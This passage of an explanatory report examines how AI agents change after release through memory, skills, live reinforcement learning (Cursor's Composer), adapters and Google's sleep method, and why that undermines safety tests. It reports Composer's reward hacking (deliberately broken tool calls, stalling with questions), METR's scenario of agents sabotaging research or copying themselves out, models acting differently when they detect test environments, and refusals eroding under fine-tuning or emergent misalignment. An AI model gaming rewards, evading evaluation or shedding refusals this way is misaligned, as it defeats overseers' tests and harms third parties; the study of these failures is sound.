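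Software can do some of the reading. Mao and colleagues built a checker that examines each skill as the agent writes it and can delete or narrow unsafe passages but cannot add text. It also tracks how each skill performs in later tasks and retires any that cause harm. On one agent, it cut harm in the new session from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a check that runs at retrieval, before the model writes anything. It caught 97 and 98 per cent of the violations in the two invented workplaces, but its scores imply around half of its alarms were false.

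Reading a store becomes less practical as it grows. Each of the invented workplaces produced about 4,000 interactions, which would take a person about 67 hours to read at one minute each. Even someone who read them all might find nothing to delete, because the harm can come from a combination of entries, or from using information in the wrong setting, with no single entry at fault. Zhao and colleagues found that retrieving more lessons at a time made an agent less safe, although each lesson was harmless by itself, and there was nothing wrong with either of the severance emails.

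Sharing a store makes deletion harder too. Anthropic lets several agents use the same store, and dreaming merges lessons from many sessions, so one agent's bad habit can reach all of them. Once a background process has turned that habit into a general rule, removing the original note doesn't remove the rule. Restoring an earlier version does, but it also erases everything useful the agents have learned since. Operators can make a store read-only for most agents, which prevents this spread but loses some of the benefit of sharing. Consumers see less than operators do, since ChatGPT's users review and correct a summary of the memories that dreaming has built up.

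### Better software around the same weights

Post-training enhancements are techniques, such as better prompts, tools, or extra attempts at a problem, that make a finished model more capable without building a new one. Some retrain the model, but many leave the weights unchanged. Testers who estimate the upper limit of a model's capabilities therefore have to allow for software that doesn't exist yet.

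Anthropic's outcomes feature lets a developer write down what a good result looks like. A separate grader, which can't see the agent's reasoning, checks the work against that standard and sends it back with corrections. Anthropic reports that this raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over ordinary prompting, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. It says customers have reported much larger gains from memory. The legal software company Harvey reportedly saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its own tests with dreaming, and the Japanese company Rakuten reportedly cut first-pass errors by 97 per cent. These are promotional claims without published methods, and they concern particular workflows, where a few saved workarounds may remove most of the failures.

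Independent results are more mixed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites a benchmark on which agents that wrote their own skills scored 1.3 percentage points lower on average than agents with none. Only one of the five configurations improved. *EvoGuard* (2026) found that an agent that adopts every rewrite of a skill can end up with a worse skill than it started with. The survey contrasts these failures with Voyager, a game-playing agent that writes skills as code and keeps only those that work when it runs them. Agents seem to improve most reliably where they can check automatically whether something worked. That is some reason for concern about cyberattacks, because an attacker can usually see whether an attempt to break into a computer worked.

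The surrounding software can also change what a model refuses. Shao and colleagues used a program to search for better ways of organising a model's work, running it for 20 rounds on ordinary coding exercises. The best arrangement, which had the model write three answers and then combined them, looked innocuous. But refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, because the combining step favoured more detailed answers, which were often more harmful. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found a comparable effect when they ran GPT-5.4 on two platforms that let an agent work inside a user's computer. As the agent's memory filled with routine work, the rate at which it exposed passwords and other credentials levelled off at 10 per cent on one platform and reached 30 per cent on the other. The weights were the same on both platforms, though the size of the gap is imprecise because there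 were only 20 test tasks.

These findings limit how long a test result remains valid, but they don't refute the inability argument, which already calls for a margin of safety. When a model fails a dangerous task with the tools available in January, the result applies to the model combined with those tools, so the developer needs to repeat the test when the tools improve.

### Weights that change after all

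Fixed weights limit a system only until a customer orders fine-tuning or the owner of a downloaded copy changes them. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that testers allow for this to some extent by examining several versions before release, including fine-tuned copies and copies without safety training. These tests show roughly what a customer's fine-tuning might bring out, but they can't cover everything the owners of a downloaded copy might do to it over several years.

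Developers also change a model's weights without changing its name. In April 2025 OpenAI did this to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The app showed no version number that would have let users see that the model had changed. After such a change, the model people use is no longer the one outsiders tested, unless they test again. But each version was still a finished checkpoint, so OpenAI could bring back the old one.

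### Danger before release

Another objection is that testing at release comes too late, even if the released model is fixed. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made this case in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Testing before sale suits cars and toys because their main risk is to the people who use them. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, as a dangerous pathogen can while still in a laboratory.

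METR describes several ways a model could lead to harm before its public release. Thieves could steal the weights and use them to cause harm, which testing before release does little to prevent. Employees could misuse a model that the public doesn't know exists. An AI agent with goals its developers didn't intend could sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers while staff were using it, or even during training. METR also points out that withdrawing a product or ending internal use of a model doesn't remove the risk of theft, which remains for as long as the company holds the weights.

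Fixed weights help little with any of this. During training, the weights are still changing. A thief can retrain a stolen copy, so tests of the original apply only to the thief's starting point. Internal use is a partial exception, because staff usually work with a saved checkpoint that the company could have tested first. METR asks for roughly that. It wants tests for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use, along with better forecasts of what the next model will be able to do, stronger security and more disclosure. It still considers testing before public release necessary and mainly criticizes the timing, so a company could meet much of the criticism by testing its checkpoints earlier, without giving up fixed weights.

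### The ceiling that remains

Fixed weights limit how a model responds to a given text. Let θ stand for the weights and c for everything in the context window, including the developer's instructions, the conversation, any retrieved notes and the output of tools. The probability of each possible reply is then p_θ(· | c). Long conversations, notes and better prompts change c, but they cannot change how the model responds to a particular c, because that depends on θ.

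In principle, fixed weights limit a system to the best the model can do when given the most helpful possible text. In practice, nobody can search for that text, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10^5000 different inputs of 1,000 tokens each. A good test score shows that some input brings out an ability, but a bad score may only mean that the testers haven't found the right input. Fine-tuning a copy of the model, as Clymer and colleagues propose, solves only part of this problem.

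The size of the context window sets a tighter limit, because whatever a frozen model learns after release has to fit in the window each time the model uses it. *When Refusals Fail* found that agents' performance had dropped sharply by the time the context reached about 100,000 tokens, even in models that accept more than a million. So a frozen model can't build up a specialist's command of a subject over thousands of cases, as a model that updated its weights might.

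This limit applies to each reply, not to a whole task. An agent can split a problem into hundreds of steps, write down intermediate results, run programs and call on other AI models, and the abilities it gains this way needn't be in its own weights. Fixed weights also don't guarantee that an agent will keep refusing what it refused in testing. In the work of Shao and colleagues, for example, a coding agent's refusals fell by almost half.

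The tested ceiling holds for a whole system only if the operator also fixes the tools, the permissions and the maximum size of the memory, and if the testers examine the system at those limits. For CodeBot, that would mean testing it at the end of a long session, with a full file of notes and every tool a customer is allowed to connect. If something still goes wrong, the operator can return to the original model by deleting the notes and disconnecting the tools.

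## Methods for updating a model's weights while it is in use

An operator can't delete what a model has learned in its weights the way it can delete notes, and how much control the operator keeps depends on the update method. A company can retrain one model for all users every few hours, or train a small add-on for each customer. Researchers have also built networks with parts that adjust themselves as they read, and networks that update during scheduled pauses. These designs differ in which weights change, how often, who receives the changes, and whether anybody can examine or reverse them.

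### Shared updates every few hours

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, runs the best-documented loop of this kind in a commercial product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on its customers' work. Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts a model so that outputs that earned high scores become more likely. Cursor had already used the method on Tab, its smaller autocomplete model.

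Each cycle has five steps:

1. Customers work with the current checkpoint, and software in the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into reward signals, which score what the model did.
3. A training algorithm calculates from the scores how to adjust all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
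5. If the results are good, the company releases the new checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. These are technically new versions because each cycle produces a finished checkpoint. But each one is trained on what customers did earlier that day, and nobody decides what it should learn.

Updating quickly helps because training works best on feedback about the version being adjusted. Researchers call this on-policy training. If Cursor trained today's model on reactions to last week's, learning would be harder, and the company would run a greater risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helped.

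Developers, including Cursor, normally train coding models in simulated environments. A simulated computer can be very realistic, but a simulated user is much harder to build, and live training uses real people instead. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast interview published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer 2 at Cursor, gave another reason for wanting realism. He said that a model can sometimes tell that it is in a fake environment, and then behaves differently than it does in production.

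Live training can't replace simulation entirely. In a simulation, a developer can have the model attempt one task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, but a real customer provides only one attempt. Strange answers, which waste only some computing time in a simulation, also reach people who are trying to work when the model is trained live. Customers won't use a poor model, so it would never collect the feedback it needs to improve. Cursor therefore brings Composer up to a good standard before training it live. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies much of the computing infrastructure, called live training the "cherry on top".

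Cursor's published gains are modest. The company compared versions of Composer 1.5 among people using Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model. The rate at which Composer's edits stayed in the customer's code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. Cursor did not publish sample sizes or starting rates. The first two measures also resemble the signals the training rewards, so they are weak evidence that the code itself improved.

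### Reward hacking in Composer

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues disclosed two cases in Composer. In one, the model exploited how Cursor handled tool calls, which the model often has to make to do things such as read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the call was invalid. Composer learned to issue a deliberately broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty.

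A simple scoring rule shows why training would teach the model to make broken calls. Suppose that success scores +1 and failure −1, and that the model succeeds with probability p. An honest attempt then scores 2p − 1 on average, which is negative when p is less than one half. A broken call scores 0 because the example is discarded, so it beats an honest attempt on any task the model would fail more often than not. Cursor's solution was to count broken calls as failures. In this example, a broken call would then score −1, and an honest attempt would always score higher on average unless success was impossible.

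The other case was harder to spot because Cursor wants Composer to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and there was no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. A quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, and without a correction the rate of editing would have fallen sharply. The company noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. This habit might also improve a model's result on one of Cursor's published measures, since a larger share of its edits would survive if it made only the safe ones.

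Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also easier to catch. A simulated benchmark records the higher score, whereas customers who can't get their work done will complain, so each hack serves as a bug report. If the reward captures what users want, they say, a model that earns more of it must be better. In both of their examples, the reward did not capture what users want. Customers may well have disliked the broken calls, but Cursor was throwing those examples away.

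Timing also limits the argument. Most Composer sessions are short, and the model gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. That is long enough for a user to find that a program won't run, but a security flaw may take months to surface, and by then Cursor will have trained many later versions on the user's initial approval. The company expects agents to work for longer without supervision, which would make feedback rarer but more informative, since users would be judging finished work. Cassano said Cursor was trying to shorten the cycle while it settled the training configuration, and would have to lengthen it again as tasks grew longer.

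### Limits on shared updates

Everyone who uses the current version of Composer receives the same update, so a change that suits most customers also reaches the rest. The published design includes no limit on how far the weights may move. In practice, Dzhulgakov told Sequoia Capital, reinforcement learning makes precise adjustments, and relatively few weights change in any one training step. The engineers therefore send only the differences between versions to distant data centres, in files that may be 20 times smaller than the full model. Small changes can still add up, since a five-hour cycle allows more than 140 releases a month, each with only a few hours for testing.

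A company can easily reverse an update if it keeps its old checkpoints. Fireworks built a system that uses full snapshots and the differences between versions to reproduce each version bit for bit. Going back to an earlier checkpoint removes everything Composer has learned since, useful or not.

This method is also used at a much larger scale than the others. Composer 2 started from Kimi 2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights, of which about 30 billion are active at a time. In discussing Composer 2, Cassano said Cursor was already doing live updating, but the published gains are for Composer 2's predecessor.

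Researchers are testing training loops that need simpler rewards. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a system that extracts lessons from users' sessions, trains them into the model on a central server, sends the updated model back to users and repeats the process. The hope is that a better model will have better sessions and so yield better lessons, but the loop could presumably reinforce bad habits in the same way.

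*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that needs no reward scores or ratings. If a programmer complains that CodeBot has used an outdated function name, the method compares the original answer with what the model would have written if it had seen the complaint first, and trains the weights towards the better answer. In tests on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the method improved instruction-following on standard benchmarks without making the model worse at other things.

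A complaint does not always show who else the correction should apply to. Suppose the programmer writes, "Use the new name, and stop adding so many comments." Everyone who uses the library needs the new name, but her view on comments may be a matter of taste. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one message can imply several changes that suit different conditions, or give no sound basis for a lasting change. It proposes selective updates, which limit each change to the kind of task it suits.

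### Small adapters for individual customers

A developer can also leave the shared weights alone and train a small adapter for one customer, which keeps that customer's preferences from affecting the others. The best-known technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input, x, by a large table of weights, W. LoRA freezes W and trains two narrow tables, A and B, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx.

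If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If the narrow tables A and B have a width, or rank, of 16, they contain 131,072 weights between them, less than 1 per cent as many. A provider can hold one copy of the large model in memory and add the right adapter when a customer's request arrives.

If CodeBot worked this way, the provider would collect a company's corrections, train its adapter on them overnight, and load the new adapter the next morning. The change would apply to all of the company's staff and to nobody else. The provider could choose how often to repeat this, since training an adapter takes much less compute than training the whole model.

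Adapters are the easiest weight-based method to reverse. Removing the adapter file returns the customer to exactly the model the testers examined, much as deleting a note does. The operator can't remove a single correction, though, because the matrices A and B store all the corrections together. It would have to go back to an older copy of the adapter or train a new one without the unwanted examples.

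An adapter of rank 16 can alter a layer's response in at most 16 independent directions, but its rank does not limit the size of the change in each direction. In the experiment by Marek and colleagues, training only a small set of added weights caused more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists low-rank adaptation among the methods that often cause catastrophic forgetting when developers apply them repeatedly.

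Most commercial customisation of weights is still a one-off job that a customer orders, as with OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Fireworks says it helps many customers fine-tune models with reinforcement learning. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work, using the same live training, but has not said whether these would be adapters or separate full models.

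One obstacle is the amount of data needed. Cursor's training signal is noisy even with billions of tokens per cycle, and it needs large batches to make progress. A firm whose programmers generated 50 million tokens a day would take 20 days to produce one billion. An adapter has far fewer weights, so it may need less data, and methods that learn from the content of a complaint learn more from each message than methods that reduce it to a score. Even so, a small firm's adapter would probably change less often than Composer does, and each update would reflect the habits of a few people.

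### Memory modules that learn while they read

Cursor's loop and customer adapters both separate using the model from training it, even if only by a few hours. Titans, a design from Google Research, removes that separation. *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) presents it as a way to handle very long inputs by updating a model's core memory while it runs. The transformer, the standard design for language models, looks back at earlier text using a mechanism called attention, which requires steeply more computation as the text gets longer.

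Titans adds a module whose weights serve as the memory. As the model reads, the module takes gradient steps, the small, error-reducing adjustments used in training. More surprising text produces a larger error and therefore a larger change to the weights. If CodeBot had such a module and read a software manual, passages that matched what it already knew would change the module's weights little, and a page giving a function's new name would change them more.

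Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) extend the idea in *Introducing Nested Learning*. They describe an ordinary transformer as having memory at two speeds. Attention follows the immediate context, while the feedforward layers, which hold most of what the model learned in training, stay fixed afterward. Nested Learning treats a model as a set of nested learning problems, each with its own update rate. Their prototype, Hope, is a version of Titans with an added chain of memory blocks that update at different speeds.

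Each block in the chain has a chunk size, C, which is the number of tokens it processes between updates. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues give the rule, which in simplified form is

θ_new = θ − Σ η_t f(θ; x_t),

where θ is the block's weights, x_t is what it receives at token t, f is the correction that the training algorithm suggests, and η_t sets the size of the step. The sum runs over the last C tokens. A block with a chunk size of 1,000 collects a thousand corrections and applies them all at once, and at every other moment its weights stay as they are. Fast blocks adapt quickly and soon overwrite what they have learned. Slow blocks hold on to patterns that persist.

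The case that Hope is a better way to read long texts is reasonable at small scale. The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting* reports a comparison of models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. Hope's perplexity was about 13 (lower is better), against about 14 for Titans and 20 for a transformer. On reasoning benchmarks, Hope scored about 58, against 57 for Titans and 52 for the transformer. Most of the improvement over the transformer therefore came with Titans, and Hope's extra levels added little on these tests.

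Behrouz and Mirrokni say that Nested Learning might reduce catastrophic forgetting or even avoid it completely. Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI models at IBM, disagreed in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*. He thought the results did not resolve forgetting, though spreading updates over several timescales could reduce interference with earlier learning. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues have since come close to his view. They write that Hope can postpone forgetting but uses the same amount of the model's capacity, because it stores new knowledge without compressing it further.

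Two identical copies of a model with a memory module will have different weights as soon as they read different texts. Only the modules change, but they change while the system is in use, so there is no finished checkpoint to test before somebody depends on the result. The operator decides whether the change lasts. If the modules are reset to their starting weights at the end of each session, the effect is much like in-context learning. If the slow blocks keep their new weights, the system has learned permanently, and the effects carry over to anyone who later uses that copy.

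Lee, McLeish and colleagues take a middle course in *Language Models Need Sleep*, a separate paper with the same title as Google's. Their model periodically stops, goes over its recent context several times, writes the content into a set of fast-changing weights, and clears the stored context. The extra computation takes place during these pauses, so replies are no slower. The researchers tested the method on controlled synthetic tasks.

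### Scheduled offline consolidation

Google's sleep method also uses pauses, but it aims to move what a model has learned into long-term weights. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues published the paper in June 2026, and Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented it to a wider audience on October 27. Its terms come from an analogy with the brain, which is thought to stabilise recent memories during sleep. The model's fast memory blocks adapt as it processes new input while awake. During sleep, it receives little or no input and goes through two stages, consolidation and dreaming.

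Consolidation happens just before a fast block is due to change its weights, since the change may wipe out what the block has stored. Suppose one block updates every 1,000 tokens and the next, slower one every 10,000. The fast block will change ten times before the slow one changes once, so the model must save its contents ten times. On each occasion it does the following:

1. It computes the fast block's new weights but does not apply them yet.
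2. It activates a small set of unused weights in the slower block. These are a pair of narrow tables, as in an adapter, and the paper calls them a low-rank expert.
3. It trains only the new expert, with everything else frozen, until the model with the fast block's new weights behaves as the model did before.
4. It applies the fast block's update, clears any experts that the fast block had accumulated, and starts using the new one.

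In step 3 the old state of the model acts as a teacher and the new state as a student, which is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. The researchers found that the student gained the knowledge this way but didn't learn to use it. They added an exercise in which the student completes a passage that the teacher began and is rewarded for ending up close to the teacher's version. One part of the reward depends on whether the meaning is the same. The other depends on the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. If a ten-token answer differs from the teacher's by two substitutions, this second part is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8, provided the difference is below a set threshold.

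In the dreaming stage, the model writes its own training material. Given a passage, it generates several pieces of text, called dreams, while randomly chosen experts mix in unrelated knowledge. A filter keeps the dreams that seem likely to teach the model the most, along with a few random ones. The method then fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each remaining dream and gives a reward of 1 if the copy does better on a test and 0 otherwise. Over many rounds, the model learns to write more useful dreams.

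Dreaming builds on SEAL, a 2025 method by Zweiger and colleagues in which a model also writes its own training examples and learns from whether they helped. SEAL's fine-tuning takes a lot of computation, so it can try only a few examples at a time, and repeated use risks making the model forget what it learned earlier. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues compared the two methods by training models on passages from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and then asking the questions without showing the passages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

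| Method | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning without dreams | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| Full sleep method | 48.9 | 46.2 |

The full method beat SEAL by about two percentage points with one passage and three with 200. The 200-passage test had 974 questions, so three points is about 29 more correct answers. Removing dreaming lowered the scores by 13 and 10 points respectively, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from self-written training material, a technique SEAL already used. The best version answered fewer than half the questions correctly. A model that kept the passages in a file and looked them up would presumably do much better.

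On a test of abstract puzzles, the sleep method solved 80 per cent and SEAL 72.5 per cent. The test had only eight puzzles, so one puzzle is worth 12.5 points, more than the 7.5-point gap between the methods. The researchers had also removed puzzles that could not be solved under standard settings.

Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, rose from 73.8 to 79.2 per cent on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, but only from 68.1 to 69.0 per cent on the 2025 problems. Each year's competition has 30 problems, so the 2024 gain is equivalent to fewer than two problems.

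The strongest result came from a test of forgetting, in which the team gave models material on Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from their original training, and had them translate phrases into English. When models learned the languages one after the other, those using in-context learning lost most of their gains, and those given ordinary fine-tuning forgot at least one language. A version of Hope with three stages of consolidation did almost as well as when it had learned each language separately. More stages helped, but updating the slowest memory more often worsened retention, as the stability-plasticity trade-off would predict.

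### Limits on consolidation

During consolidation, only the new expert learns, so it is clear which weights change. The fast blocks, however, keep changing their own weights, and the paper describes no equivalent freeze for dreaming, which trains the model on text that nobody has reviewed. In the paper's suggested implementation, the spare experts exist from the start and stay switched off until they are needed, so their number is limited. The slowest block will presumably run out of spare capacity, because it has no slower block to pass its knowledge to.

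Some coverage of the October post claimed that Google's model makes itself smarter. Search Engine Journal replied that, according to the post, the method works within a fixed architecture and under training rules that people wrote. People control when the model sleeps and how the filter works, but they don't choose which facts it keeps.

The same article describes a "consolidation window", the time between a false fact's entry into fast memory and the next sleep. The fact is easy to correct during this window. Afterwards, correcting it would require removing it from the long-term weights without damaging the rest, which researchers don't yet know how to do reliably. An operator that saved a copy of the model before each sleep could restore that copy, but would lose everything else the model consolidated that night.

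Which users share a change to the weights depends on how the model is deployed, which the research does not specify. If a company ran one sleeping model for everybody, a consolidated error would reach all its users, as with Composer. Giving each customer a separate copy would keep errors local, but the company would have to store and check many diverging models.

### How the designs compare

| Design | What changes | How often | Who shares the change | Limits on the change | How to undo it | Largest scale |
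|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared updates (Cursor) | Any of the weights | About every five hours | All users of the model | No fixed limit; tests before release | Restore an old checkpoint | Commercial product; Composer 2's base has about a trillion weights |
| Customer adapters | Small added tables | Usually once, on request; could be nightly | One customer | Location and rank, but not strength | Remove the adapter | One-off tuning, sold commercially |
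| Memory modules (Titans, Hope) | Designated memory blocks | During reading | Users of that running copy | Location | Restore the starting weights | 1.3 billion weights |
| Offline consolidation (sleep) | New experts and fast blocks, plus changes from dreaming | At intervals set by the amount of text processed | Users of that copy | Location, during consolidation only | Restore the copy saved before sleep | 8 billion weights |

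Harmon and colleagues found that larger models tended to forget less in further training, so Google's experiments on small models may overstate how much a larger commercial model would forget. On the other hand, those experiments covered only hundreds of passages or a few tasks, while a popular assistant would face millions of users for months.

### Products and research

Of the four designs, only shared updating has clear evidence of continual use in a product. Unlike most developers of general assistants, Cursor gets quick reactions from its users and can see those reactions in the code, for example in whether an edit stays. A chatbot that answers questions about health or law has no comparable signal, since a user may be pleased with a wrong answer and never find out it was wrong.

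Google has not said it will use the sleep method in its products. Search Engine Journal notes that the October post gives no timetable, no figure for the compute a sleep cycle uses and no outside replication. In the experiments, new facts came from documents, not users' conversations, so claims that Google's models will soon learn from people's chats go beyond the evidence. Search Engine Journal still expects some version to reach products, because Google has often published research and then shipped parts of it. It also lists results that would prove it wrong, including a sleep cycle that uses as much compute as a full training run, or no sign of updates between releases within about 18 months.

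Anthropic's "dreaming" feature shares its name with methods that update weights, but it rewrites files and leaves the weights unchanged. At launch, it was a research preview open only to approved developers, according to Techzine's *Anthropic introduces "dreaming" for Claude Managed Agents*.

Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes research published by Anthropic on November 6 in which a model played the video game Pokémon Red and kept notes. The model had recorded a building on the wrong side of a mountain, so when it left the building, it acted as if it had already crossed the mountain. It fell off the same ledge three times and then walked back to the previous town. After a dreaming session, in which it compared its notes with a word-for-word log and corrected the entry, the model went straight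 back into the cave and reached the next city in just under 2,000 steps.

That was one demonstration in a game, and the correction was possible because the mistake was in a readable note. If it had gone into the weights, further training might still have taught the model to avoid the ledge, but nobody could have opened a file to find out why it kept falling.

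## How learning in use makes earlier safety tests unreliable

When a model's weights change after release, its safety test results describe only the weights it started with. That matters if ordinary use also changes the behaviour the tests measured, such as refusing harmful requests. Researchers have proposed several ways this could happen, but they have tested most of them by deliberately fine-tuning a model on chosen examples, which is a single event and easier to control than months of learning from customers. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect weight-based learning to cause the same faults, and cite results from one-off training as the closest evidence.

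### How refusals could erode

In the essay by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a hypothetical assistant called CodeBot passes its tests before release. It refuses to write malware, gives limited help with known security flaws, and writes secure code by default. After release, some users object when it refuses. One might write, "I'm a security professional, I need this for penetration testing". Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. Some of these users are telling the truth, but many others are just annoyed developers with work to finish. If CodeBot's weights move towards whatever satisfies users, it learns that people who object are usually legitimate. Over thousands of conversations it refuses less often, even though nobody has attacked it.

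User ratings would not correct this. Suppose 1,000 people object to a refusal and 980 of them have honest reasons. If CodeBot gives in, it pleases all 1,000, including the 20 who want to break into somebody else's computer. The owners of those computers aren't in the conversation and can't rate it, so giving in gets better ratings every time.

The scenario is hypothetical, and Barez thinks that continual learning at scale is still some way off for leading models. But Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews the early results. One team removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples written for the purpose. Another found that Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model, became less safe after training on school mathematics problems. A third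 found that the harmless examples that did the most damage tended to contain lists, bullet points or mathematical formats.

Ordinary data usually does limited damage. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Rim and colleagues in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by about 6.5 per cent in models of the standard design. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found that harmless data did comparatively little damage.

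They then tested a case much closer to Barez's scenario. They trained models on harmless requests that the original model tended to refuse, paired with ordinary helpful answers. The models learned to answer those requests, but they also began to answer harmful ones they had previously refused, even though no harmful requests had appeared in the training.

The effect of training carried over to harmful requests only under two conditions. The original model had to refuse the training requests often, so that training had a lot to reverse, and the requests could not share an obvious surface feature that explained the refusals. In one comparison, the original model refused two sets of harmless requests about equally often, 91 and 94 per cent of the time. After training on the first set, the model failed to refuse 69 per cent of harmful requests. After training on the second, where the words that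 triggered refusals always appeared in the same place, it failed to refuse 5 per cent. The second model had apparently learned to ignore those words in that position and kept its general tendency to refuse.

CodeBot's refusals would probably meet both conditions, since users phrase their requests in many ways. The main difference is that Wang, Hu and colleagues chose examples that provoked refusals, whereas most of CodeBot's training material would come from routine programming. They found that the damage grew with the share of refusal-provoking examples and that mixing in ordinary data only partly prevented it. Their models were small, with three to eight billion weights, and they ran each version of the comparison above only once, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large gap between them.

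How developers train a model to refuse also seems to affect how well its refusals survive later fine-tuning. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) argues that current models learn to give nearly the same stock refusal to all sorts of harmful requests. This refusal is easy to learn and easy to overwrite because the model hasn't connected it to anything specific in the request. Adding more safety examples to the training did not reliably preserve refusals. Training the model towards a different kind of safe response preserved them better and kept the model useful. Some of the erosion may therefore come from a particular style of safety training, which developers can change.

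### Many small updates

A learning system would make many small changes to its weights, while a typical fine-tuning experiment makes one larger change. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests that small changes are less dangerous. It uses an idea from Peng and colleagues, the safety basin, which is the region around a model's original weights where the model stays safe. If S(θ) measures how badly a model with weights θ fails a safety test, and θ_align stands for the weights after safety training, the basin is

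B = {θ : S(θ) ≤ S_threshold, with θ connected to θ_align}.

"Connected" means that a path runs from the original weights to θ without leaving the safe region. The model's safety hardly changes inside the basin but collapses just outside it. One large update can move a model out of the basin, while many small ones might leave it inside.

Small updates add up when they move the weights in a consistent direction. If each of 10,000 updates moved the weights one unit in a random direction, the weights would typically end up only about 100 units from where they started, because most of the movement would cancel out. If every update moved them in the same direction, they would end up 10,000 units away. Users who keep objecting to refusals would tend to move the weights in one direction, unlike random variation in customers' work.

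Small updates are also harder to notice. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes drift that develops over hundreds or thousands of interactions with nothing detectably wrong at any single step. The survey cites simulations by Lam and colleagues in which an agent's behaviour had diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions. It treats that number as a rough order of magnitude, because real inputs may vary much more or less than the simulated ones. If the edge of the basin really is sharp, comparing each version with the previous one could also be falsely reassuring, because a model could score well until the update that takes it over the edge.

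Frequent updates can also repair a model. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that a developer who saw a learning system misbehave in a new situation could quickly retrain it to handle that situation properly. Developers now often add an instruction to the text the model reads before each conversation instead, which may be less robust. However, the post also notes that a method that teaches new skills well may not teach good conduct equally well.

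### Narrow training with broad effects

Further training can also give a model bad behaviour that nobody taught it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model went on to write insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they saw no such effect after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. Since insecure code alone did not produce the effect, the cause seemed to be what the code implied about the assistant writing it.

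The often-quoted rate of 20 per cent comes from eight questions the team selected afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect that bad code has by training models on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. This is worrying for systems that learn in use, because users are less likely to notice and reject subtle errors. The team also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each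 answer and never sees a bad example to copy.

The researchers looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features people can try to interpret. One feature, which they associated with a toxic character, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models, and strengthening single features produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. On this account, a model learns about bad characters from ordinary text before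 its safety training, and further training on a narrow task can make it behave like one of them.

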